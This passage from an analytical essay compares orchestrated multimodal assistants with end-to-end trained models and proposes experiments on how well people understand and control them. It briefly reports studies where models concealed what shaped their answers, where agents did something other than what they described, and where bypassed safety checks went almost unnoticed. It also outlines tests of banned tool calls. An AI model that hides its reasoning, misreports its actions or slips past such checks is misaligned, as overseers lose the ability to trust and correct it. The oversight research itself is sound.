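| Medium | 63.3% | +6.6 | 68.5% | +6.2 |
| Long | 56.3% | +12.9 | 58.7% | +13.9 |

A model can examine only a limited number of frames, and these cover a smaller share of what happens in a long video. A transcript covers all the speech in little space. The gains are consistent with the formula because here the transcript is added to the pictures rather than substituted for the audio. Measuring what the transcript loses would require giving the same model the soundtrack itself.

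### An expert against the system that uses it

*Agent-Omni* comes closer to isolating the effect of the hand-overs because it compares an orchestrated system with one of its parts, Qwen2.5-Omni, working alone (see table). In the full system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the controller and also handles images and video. Qwen2.5-Omni is the audio expert, although it could handle the images and video too.

| Test | Orchestrated system | Qwen2.5-Omni alone |
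|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni (matching events in sound and picture) | 60.03% | 53.72% |
| OmniBench (questions that combine modalities) | 49.56% | 45.18% |
| OmniInstruct (instructions that combine modalities) | 77.50% | 81.06% |
| MELD (emotion in spoken dialogue) | 51.97% | 38.35% |
| Average time per question on Daily-Omni | 16.7 seconds | 0.27 seconds |

The orchestrated system scored higher in three of the four accuracy comparisons, but its controller was far stronger than the model it was compared with. On MMLU, a text-only test of general knowledge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.0% and Qwen2.5-Omni 70.7%. The system's six-point lead on Daily-Omni is therefore weak evidence that orchestration preserves information well. Another table in the paper gives the system slightly lower accuracy (58.73% on Daily-Omni and 74.88% on OmniInstruct) under what appears to be the same three-round limit.

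The system's loss to Qwen2.5-Omni on OmniInstruct is more informative, because it happened despite the system's better controller. Relevant information may have been lost when the experts passed their results to the controller as text. Alternatively, Qwen2.5-Omni may have trained on similar examples, which would have given it an advantage unrelated to the conversion to text.

Agent-Omni beat Qwen2.5-Omni by more than 13 points on emotion recognition, even though its controller, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, can't process audio and all its information about the recordings must have come through Qwen2.5-Omni. In Billa's tests on recordings from the same collection, the strongest cascade scored 51.8% from transcripts alone, almost exactly what Agent-Omni achieved. A good language model can infer a lot about emotion from what people say, so the controller may have succeeded by reasoning well about the words,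 with little help from the tone.

The system took 16.7 seconds per question, about sixty times as long as Qwen2.5-Omni, and that delay would make it impractical for most spoken conversation. Part of the delay comes from repeated rounds in which the controller checks the combined answer and requests more information from the experts. These rounds can recover details missing from the first description, but on Daily-Omni, allowing three rounds instead of one raised accuracy by less than one point.

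### A proof that separate reports preserve more

Zhang and colleagues give a formal proof for their claim that specialised sub-agents preserve more information. Let q be the question, E₁ to E_R the evidence from experts on R different modalities, and E₀ the evidence that a single model retains internally. Their Proposition 2 states that, under certain assumptions:

> I(Y; E₁, …, E_R | q) > I(Y; E₀ | q)

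The proof adds up the information about the answer one modality at a time, starting with what the first expert's evidence provides, then adding what the second provides beyond the first, and so on. It assumes that the single model's evidence can be divided into one component per modality without losing information, and adds up those components in the same way. If each expert adds at least as much as the corresponding component, and one adds more, the experts' total must be larger.

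The algebra is sound, but the proposition assumes the disputed claim that experts are at least as informative as a joint model at every step, which is most of what it is meant to prove. That claim may well be true when a large specialist is compared with a small joint model, but it can fail because of a single badly chosen question.

Take the sarcastic traveller again, and suppose that the remark is sincere whenever the board shows the train on time and sarcastic whenever it shows a delay. Each happens half the time. The transcript by itself provides no information about which it is. The board provides the whole missing bit, but only if the vision expert mentions the delay:

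> expert reports the delay: 0 + 1 = 1 bit
>
> expert reports only the platform: 0 + 0 = 0 bits

A joint model that processed the photograph and the remark together might have retained the delay without being asked about it. The orchestrated system has it only if the controller identified the delay as relevant or the expert happened to include it. Text that mentions the delay makes up for the missing tone, because the delay is more reliable evidence of how the remark was meant than the voice would be.

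The proof also depends on the main agent losing no relevant information, which is doubtful even in Zhang and colleagues' own system. Orchestra-o1 summarises what each sub-agent found, then compresses the accumulated history to fit the main agent's input length limit. It is designed to keep the most relevant parts, but a detail that seems unimportant in one round may matter in a later one.

The proposition also applies to a predictor that makes the best possible use of its evidence. Peng and Nuchged's models fell well short of that with tone, and a text-based controller can misread a good report. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much information either kind of system retained. Orchestra-o1's ten-point lead over the best end-to-end model in their tests is compatible with the proposition, but could just as easily have come from better planning.

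## Whether models and modalities are easier to add

Supporters of orchestration also claim that developers can upgrade or extend an assistant without retraining it. This claim covers replacing an expert, adding another expert for a modality the assistant already handles, and adding a new modality.

| Change | Orchestrated system | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an expert, such as the vision model | Name the new expert in the router's table, adapt its output format if necessary, and repeat the tests | Connect a new encoder through an adapter, usually train further, and repeat the tests |
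| Add an expert for a known modality, such as a reader of printed text | Add a control token, a table entry and a line in the controller's prompt, then test whether the controller uses the new expert at the right times | Collect more data of that kind and train further, since there is no separate part to add |
| Add a new modality, such as 3D objects | Do all of the above, and write code that accepts the new input and gives it an evidence key | Add an encoder and adapter, collect data that pairs the new modality with text, and train on a mixture that includes the old modalities |

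In Xie and colleagues' system, each table entry also lists the inputs the expert needs and the format of its output. The tokens that call experts all follow one pattern, so a developer can add an expert without changing the code that reads the tokens. This is far less work than a training run if a suitable expert already exists, but for an unusual sensor, someone might have to train one first.

Xie and colleagues also overstate the work needed to extend end-to-end systems when they write that a new modality generally requires "complete retraining". They themselves describe Freeze-Omni, whose developers kept the language model fixed and trained only the parts that connect it to speech, using 60,000 dialogues.

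### Replacing the experts

Xie and colleagues tested the first kind of change on Video-MME by replacing both vision experts with newer ones. They kept the controller, speech transcripts and video frame sampling the same.

| Vision experts | Accuracy | Calls that went to the larger expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 and 72 billion parameters | 65.58% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 and 235 billion parameters | 72.31% | 56.5% |

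The new experts added 6.7 points, or about 180 correct answers out of 2,700, without any training to connect them. This is good evidence that replacement works, but it was an easy case because both pairs come from the same model family. An expert from another developer might need different instructions or return a different kind of description. Xie and colleagues don't report how the new experts score alone, so we can't tell whether the system improved as much as the experts did.

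The experiment doesn't show that a new modality is easy to add, because the experts processed the same video frames before and after. The system has separate tokens for reading text and for mathematics, but in the experiments the same Qwen2.5-VL models handled those requests too.

The swap also changed the routing slightly. The larger expert's share of calls rose by about two percentage points, or nearly 60 questions if each led to one call. The controller's settings were meant to produce the same output for the same input, so its input may have changed, possibly because its prompt includes a summary of the available experts. The shift did no obvious harm here, but an operator who had tested the routing before the upgrade would need to test it again. Direct measurements of such shifts are hard to find.

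Replacing an expert also leaves its old descriptions in memory. An evidence key identifies the photograph but not the expert that described it. If a developer replaced the vision expert during the traveller's conversation, the router would keep using the old expert's description of the departure board, including any misread platform number. Each stored description includes the name of the model that wrote it, so a developer could find and delete the old ones.

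### Replacing the controller

Xie and colleagues also replaced the controller and report "similar" accuracy, but they publish neither the score nor the name of the replacement. They think the result suggests that the fixed list of tokens affects routing more than the choice of controller does.

Accuracy may also have stayed similar because it barely depends on which expert the controller chooses. On Video-MME, even choosing at random between the two larger Qwen2.5-VL experts would lower accuracy only slightly, so a much worse controller could score nearly as well. The controller matters far more when it has to plan a long search for evidence, as in Ma and colleagues' system.

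Leaving the controller untrained could make the system easier to extend. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their comparison controller on 7,500 successful routing examples. If a developer then added a token that wasn't in those examples, the controller might rarely use it, and the developer might have to collect new examples and fine-tune again. An untrained controller would need only a new line in its prompt. Xie and colleagues didn't test for this advantage, which would come from the lack of training rather than from the system's separate parts.

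### Giving an existing agent new inputs and outputs

*Omni-IO Skills* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests adding modalities more directly. The researchers left the models in two general-purpose agents unchanged, one running on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on Claude Sonnet 5. They added 27 Skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them, and the tools to carry them out.

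Nineteen of the Skills cover single operations, such as transcribing audio or generating a 3D model. Two produce a finished poster or video, and six coordinate sets of related outputs, such as the invitation, poster and teaser video for an event. Together they handle text, images, audio, video, documents, 3D objects and code.

The agents' own models don't process most of these files directly. For a 3D object, a tool returns data about its shape and images of it that the agent can examine. For a video, Gemini 2.5 Flash returns a summary and a timeline. The agent can therefore work with new kinds of files, but it can miss information that the conversion leaves out.

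Li and colleagues tested the agents on 90 tasks from UniM, a benchmark built by some of the same researchers. They first measured input support, the share of tasks for which an agent could process every input. It rose from 40% to 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 38.9% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 5.

They also scored the results for correctness and quality, because an agent that can open a file may still give a poor answer. They report this score both as an average over the tasks whose inputs the agent supported and as that average multiplied by the rate of input support.

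| Agent | Tasks with supported inputs | Average quality on those tasks | Quality × input support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 | 67.49 | 26.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the Skills | 90 | 74.94 | 74.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35 | 71.53 | 27.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the Skills | 90 | 77.78 | 77.78 |

The last column rose by about 48 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because of coverage. If average quality had stayed at 67.49 while input support rose to 100%, the score would have risen by 40.5 points. Higher average quality accounts for the other 7.5. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 43.7 points from coverage and 6.3 from quality.

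Even the smaller part isn't clear evidence that the agents got better at tasks they could already do. The averages cover different tasks, and the 54 or 55 extra ones may have been easier. The original agents also lost marks when they could read the inputs but couldn't produce the required output, such as an audio file. Comparing each agent with and without the Skills on its original 36 or 35 tasks would remove the difference in tasks, but Li and colleagues don't report those scores. It is still impressive that quality held up across so many new kinds of input.

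Extending the system further takes some work, but no training. To add a single operation the agent can't already perform, a developer turns it into a tool, chooses the model or service that runs it, writes the Skill's instructions and adds them to an index. To switch to another service later, the developer edits one field and restarts the tool server.

The instructions for each Skill also include a "trigger boundary", which lists similar requests that should go to other Skills. Adding a Skill may therefore require changing the instructions of existing ones. Li and colleagues compared agents that had all 27 Skills with agents that had none, so their results don't show whether adding another would interfere with the existing ones.

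### When the list of tools grows

Research on software tools suggests that adding options can make a model worse at choosing among the existing ones. *LongFuncEval* and other studies summarised in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) found that models call tools less accurately as the list grows or as similar tools are added. One of these studies, *RAG-MCP*, varied the number of tools from 1 to 11,100 and found a clear decline in accuracy.

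When tools are added, most of the loss in performance seems to come from choosing the wrong tool. In *JTPRO* (2026), models chose the right tool less often from a list of 1,000 than from a list of 500, but when they did, they still usually filled in its settings correctly. Improving the agent's prompt and the tool descriptions together raised the overall success rate of OpenAI's o3-mini by 13.2 points on the longer list. A developer may therefore be able to recover some of the loss without training, but may have to rewrite descriptions of tools that previously worked well.

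How well a model selects tools depends on how similar they are as well as how many there are. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) identifies easily confused skills as the main reason selection gets worse as a library grows. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) gives the example of two thermodynamic calculators that make slightly different assumptions. A search for the right one may return the other, and a model that receives both may still pick the wrong one. In that study, expanding a library from 100 to 500 tools didn't reliably improve results and sometimes made them worse.

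Long lists also take up space in the prompt. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a set of 58 tools whose descriptions used about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 per tool. It also reports that accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points when a language model received 100 search results instead of 10, although the longer list almost always contained what the model needed. Developers can filter the list before the model receives it, but the filter may remove the right tool.

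The list of experts in Xie and colleagues' system is probably too short for its length to matter, but experts with similar uses could cause problems. The traveller's departure board is both a picture and printed text, so if a developer added a separate text-reading expert, the controller could reasonably choose either one. If the new expert returned the words without their layout, the generator might not be able to match Leeds to its platform. Adding a good expert could then make the system fail on a request it used to handle correctly, and the developer would notice only by retesting old requests.

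### Adding a modality through training

An end-to-end model avoids this choice between experts, but its modalities share many weights, so training on one can damage skills in another, as *OmniVinci* reports.

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that gains in one modality often come with losses in another. The Qwen Team's main remedy was to mix data from single and combined modalities early in training, instead of adding the new modalities at the end. They report that the resulting base model performed about as well as text and vision models of the same size.

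They also stopped training each encoder and its adapter together while the language model stayed frozen. The encoder could learn to compensate for the frozen model's limitations, which could make its perception worse. Instead, they trained the adapter first and then the encoder.

The finished models still lost some ability with text. The table compares two generations of these models with sibling models without the additional omni-modal training.

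| Generation | Text test | Sibling | Omni-modal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 90.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) | AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | GPQA (hard science questions) | 85.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | IFBench (following instructions) | 51.1 | 52.6 |

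In the 14 text tests reported in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the larger omni-modal model scored lower than its sibling on 12, the same on one and higher on one, with an average loss of about 1.4 points. The report's claim of no "degradation" is therefore generous, although most of the losses are small. Some of them may come from differences in the final stages of training rather than from sound or video. Qwen3.8-Omni later roughly matched its sibling on two demanding tests.

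Keeping the losses this small takes a lot of training. After connecting the encoders, the Qwen Team trained all of Qwen3-Omni's weights on about 2 trillion tokens and all of Qwen3.5-Omni's on about 4 trillion. Qwen3.5-Omni still gave worse answers to spoken questions than to written ones, so the team trained it to answer a spoken question the same way it had answered the written version.

Adding a speech recogniser to an orchestrated system leaves the text model's weights unchanged, so the text model loses none of its abilities. The system's answers to text requests could still get worse if the addition changed how the controller routes them. For a small team that can't afford to train on trillions of tokens, orchestration is the easier way to add speech. A large laboratory that already plans to train its next model has less reason to prefer it.

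### Joining models by merging their weights

Model merging offers a way to limit forgetting. *Dynin-Omni* (2026) combines a model's original weights with its weights after training on new modalities:

> merged weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × weight after new training

If α is 0.5, a weight that changed from 0.2 to 0.6 during training becomes 0.4. The merged model should keep more of its old skills while gaining some of the new ones. But a model that produces new kinds of output needs new vocabulary entries, and the original model has no corresponding weights to average, so the developers handled the vocabulary separately. After the same further training, the merged version did better on both old and new modalities than the unmerged one.

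*BidirLM* (2026) merges specialist models for text, speech and images, giving each equal weight. The result is an embedding model, which turns inputs into vectors for tasks such as search and doesn't hold conversations. It scored higher than an unmerged version on benchmarks for text, images and audio.

*Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* explores whether merging could make further training unnecessary. *Dynin-Omni* and *BidirLM* both continue training after the merge, so their results support merging as an aid to training but don't show whether it could replace further training.

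Unlike merging, routing can combine experts of any design as long as they return usable text. Routing is also easier to reverse. If a new expert causes trouble, an operator can delete its entry from the router's table and keep every other upgrade. A merged model has no separate part to delete, so a developer would normally have to return to an earlier version or redo the merge without the expert that caused the problem.

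## Experiments that would test the two claims

Much of the evidence on how well people understand and control multimodal assistants comes from related systems, such as agents that write code or browse the web, or from comparisons between systems that differed in several ways at once. Researchers could test the two claims directly by building an orchestrated assistant and an end-to-end trained one from the same language model, then measuring how well people understand and steer each. Most of the methods can come from recent user studies and fault-injection experiments, in which researchers deliberately break part of a system.

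### Assistants that differ in only one way

Even when systems use the same underlying language model, as in Billa's comparison, their speech and vision parts can still differ. Researchers could get a closer match by building three assistants from one open omni-modal model, because copies of it can fill every role in an orchestrated system.

| Assistant | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Single | One call takes in the sound, picture and text together |
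| Split, untrained | Copies of the model act as recogniser, controller, vision expert and generator, and exchange only text |
| Split, trained | The same, but with a controller that the researchers have fine-tuned for routing |

The single and untrained split assistants have identical weights, so any difference between them would come from dividing the work and passing it on as text. The two split assistants differ only in the controller's training. Xie and colleagues have such a pair of controllers, but they compared only how often each produced valid tokens. The design would be complete with a single model whose parts nobody trained to work together. Merged models come closest, but they fit that description only partly.

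Developers would normally choose specialist experts over copies of one jointly trained model, so the researchers should repeat the main tests with the best ready-made experts. This would show whether the results hold for systems that people would build.

All three assistants need the same inputs, outside tools and limit on computation. A split assistant runs the model several times per question, so the single assistant should be able to use as much computation, perhaps by writing out its reasoning or answering several times and keeping the most common answer.

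People examining the single assistant should have its written reasoning, a transcript and picture description on request, and a specialist who can run probes and look for features. The specialist's tools may help more on some tests than on others. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, examined three tools that read a model's internal vectors. All three had helped investigators uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but none helped an AI agent predict how ordinary models would respond to an edited prompt any better than it could from the conversation alone.

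The material also has to be laid out equally well for every assistant. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people answered questions about what coding agents had done and where they had gone wrong. They got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question with an interactive diagram, compared with 76% and almost 100 seconds with ordinary text logs of the same runs. If an experiment used a diagram for one assistant and a raw log for another, the format alone could therefore produce a 19-point difference.

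### Predicting the answer to a changed input

In the prediction test, a participant receives the photograph of the departure board, the question about the Leeds train and the assistant's answer, "platform 9". The researchers then present a changed input, such as the same board with someone's head covering the platform column, and ask what the assistant will answer. Half the participants, chosen at random, also receive the record of the original answer, or the equivalent material for the single assistant. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out this kind of comparison formally, with everything except the explanation held constant. The score is:

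> uplift = share of correct predictions with the record − share without it

A prediction is correct if it matches what the assistant does, even when the assistant is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) uses the same rule. Without this rule, a participant could score well on an accurate assistant by reading the board alone. The test also needs many inputs on which the assistants fail.

An assistant may answer the same input differently on different runs, so Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as changing the model's behaviour if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the difference was 15 points or less. In one case, a model misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when two of the function's parameters had neutral names.

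The result can depend on how researchers change the inputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict a language model's answers to altered questions. With the model's explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The change ranged from a two-point loss to a six-point gain, depending on how the researchers altered the questions. Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Researchers should therefore fix the list of input changes before the study starts and record confidence separately from accuracy.

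Having language models make the predictions would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanation. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of language-model judges by about 15 to 30 points on average, compared with two points for people. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's answers matched theirs only about 60% of the time, although every answer was yes or no.

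### Finding a planted fault

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for the second test in *When Agentic Executions Fail*. They placed code between the parts of five agent systems and used it to introduce ten types of fault, such as corrupted outputs and requests sent to the wrong tool. For each faulty run, they kept a clean run of the same input and checked that the fault had left the expected signs. They then removed every label that would reveal the fault and mixed in runs with no fault.

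In the split assistants, the same kind of code could change "Leeds" to "Neath" in the transcript, or send a vision request to the audio expert. The single assistant has no transcript, but researchers with access to its weights could replace its internal vectors for "Leeds" with those from a recording of "Neath". Participants would then choose one of five diagnoses: a misheard question, a misread board, the wrong row, the wrong expert or no fault. Only the split assistants can call the wrong expert, so the researchers should report results for that fault separately.

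The score is the share of faulty runs in which participants name the right fault. It is reported with the share of clean runs in which they wrongly report a fault, because someone who always blamed the recogniser would catch every speech-recognition error but also report a fault in every clean run.

Most of the planted faults should be silent ones, such as a wrong but plausible platform number, because a study full of crashes would make any log look useful. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model that Zhang, Li and colleagues tested, was allowed three guesses at each fault. It identified 24 of 25 failed tools, which leave an explicit error in the log, but only three of 25 requests sent to the wrong tool and one of 25 bypassed safety checks.

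Participants should also explain what caused the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 44 failed runs labeled "incorrect verification" and found five origins, including wrong decisions, invented facts and misread observations. It also found that 72% of all failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The test should also include natural failures like these.

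The cause of a natural failure is less certain, but researchers can check a suspected cause by correcting that step and running the system again. *DoVer* (2025) uses this method and turned 49% of its failures into successes. But a second run can also succeed by luck, as *Repair or Resample?* (2026) points out. Researchers should therefore keep everything before the corrected step unchanged, and repeat the run without the correction to measure how often it succeeds by luck.

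### Altering the evidence

Testing whether the record is faithful needs no participants. The researchers change "platform 9" to "platform 6" in the vision expert's description, run the generator again and check whether the answer becomes 6. They also make irrelevant edits, such as changing the colour of the board. The score is:

> dependence = share of answers that follow a relevant edit − share that change after an irrelevant one

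If 90 of 100 answers followed the new platform number and 5 of 100 changed after an irrelevant edit, the score would be 85 points. A score near zero would mean the description hardly affects the answer, even if the record looks sensible.

In Xie and colleagues' system, the researchers have to edit both the stored description and the condensed memory, or the old number could still reach the answer.

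The edited fact must be one that the model can't know from training. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), an agent had to accept a premise denying human-caused climate change, yet its final answer barely changed (0.97 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical). The agent presumably relied on what it had learned in training. A platform number on a particular day avoids this problem.

For the single assistant, researchers can edit the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into the reasoning of three models across 45,000 samples, and the answers reliably changed. When asked why their answers had changed, the models concealed the influence of the most extreme insertions more than 90% of the time. Written reasoning can therefore affect an answer even when the model's later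 account of that answer is false, so the study should test separately whether the reasoning affects the answer and whether the later account is accurate. To test whether the answer depends on the picture itself, researchers can also replace the photograph's vectors with those from a photograph of a different board.

### Replacing the record with a false one

In the last interpretability test, half the records are genuine and half are plausible fakes. For instance, if the real description gives platform 9 but the assistant answered 6, the fake description gives 6. Participants can examine the photograph and the recording, and must decide whether the record is genuine and whether the answer is right. The main score is the share of fakes they reject minus the share of genuine records they reject.

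Such mismatches also happen by accident. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was carrying out a different action from the one the agent described.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a study with a similar structure. Each participant judged AI answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems, four of them correct and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. About 25 people saw each type of explanation. The table gives acceptance rates calculated from the published scores.

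| Material shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The full reasoning made people much more willing to accept correct answers but didn't help them reject wrong ones. Only the arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers, and the groups were so small that even this difference could be chance. An assistant's record could have the same effect as the full reasoning. Participants would then accept more correct answers but just as many wrong ones, so their average score would improve even though the record hadn't helped them catch mistakes.

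People may also trust a record because the steps look sensible. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, showed people the results of a web-browsing agent. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong results as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two displays came with different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive, but people who accepted wrong results often said the process had seemed reasonable.

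### Measuring control

The control tests should record what happens, not what the assistant claims to have done.

| Test | Procedure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction or correction | Users correct "Neath" to "Leeds" by voice, and operators correct it wherever the system allows | Share of final answers that reflect the correction, and the time it takes |
| Unwanted changes | Run a fixed set of unrelated requests before and after each correction | Share of right answers that become wrong, and the reverse |
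| Stopping | Interrupt with real requests, and also with coughs and "mhm" | Time until the loudspeaker is silent and all background work has ended, and the number of false stops |
| Forbidden calls | Ban one expert, then request it directly, indirectly and through text in a photograph | Number of banned calls that run, and of permitted calls that the ban blocks |

Experiments should let operators correct a step without starting again. The system in *From Watching to Steering*, for example, lets a user go back to any earlier step, give a new instruction and continue from there, while the original run stays visible for comparison.

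Overall accuracy can hide unwanted changes. Suppose that after a correction, 40 of 1,000 unrelated answers go from right to wrong and 36 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, but 76 answers have changed. McNemar's test, which Billa used to compare systems, uses only these two counts to determine whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Here it would show no clear overall loss, but an operator would still want to know about the 40 new mistakes.

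The forbidden-call test should run both with and without the same blocking code around every assistant. Tests without the code measure how reliably each model avoids banned calls, while tests with it mainly check for bugs. If no banned call runs in n independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 attempts without a failure, the rate might still be 1%. That would mean many banned calls for a busy assistant, so only an inspection of the code can support a guarantee.

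### How many trials

Suppose that people find 60% of the planted faults in the single assistant, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 70% with a split one. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance (the study's power) of detecting the ten-point difference if it does. With p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.7 and an average p of 0.65, the number of trials in each group is:

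> n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²
>
> n ≈ [1.322 + 0.565]² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 356

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many trials.

The formula assumes independent trials, so the study would need 712 people if each examined one fault. Having each person examine eight faults would require fewer people but more trials, because a skilled person tends to do well on all eight. The usual correction multiplies the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. With eight trials each and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, and each group needs about 605 trials, or 76 people. The study would also need many different faults, because results from a few might not apply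 to others.

Existing studies are much smaller. In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people each judge four results with the original display and four with a new one. Accuracy was 72.9% with the original and 77.1% with the new display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Even if the judgements were independent, a study of this size would detect a rise from 60% to 70% only about one time in six. The researchers acknowledge the low power. Worryingly, when people wrongly accepted a result, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the original.

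### Which results would favour which side

The case for orchestration would be strong if people found more faults and made better predictions with both split assistants than with the single one, even though the single one had its best tools. The answers would also have to change to match the altered evidence. If people did well but the answers ignored the evidence, the record would be useful but not faithful.

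Comparing the two split assistants would show whether avoiding training matters. If people did equally well with both, and both assistants' answers depended equally on the evidence, the benefit would come from the text that the parts exchange, and developers could train the controller without losing that benefit. For the results to favor training-free systems, the untrained version would have to do better on at least one of these measures.

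The results would favor end-to-end training if people using probes and written reasoning found at least as many faults in the single assistant, and if the assistant followed corrections as reliably with no more unwanted changes. A small study that finds no difference may have missed one, so the researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate, perhaps five points, and collect enough trials to rule out anything larger.

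The results would count against both sides if the records and the written reasoning made people more confident but no more accurate, and if people accepted fake records as readily as genuine ones. Neither design would then have made its assistant easier to understand.

The answer may well depend on the task. A routing record might add 15 points when the fault is a misread platform number and nothing when it is missed sarcasm. Control could also depend on the task, with the split assistants better at correcting a word and the single one better at changing how the voice sounds. An average over all tasks would hide these differences, so the researchers should choose the task types beforehand and report each one separately. Showing that the advantage is ten points larger on one type of task than on another takes about twice as many trials per group, and there are four groups instead of two, so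 the numbers above would give roughly 2,800 independent trials instead of 712.
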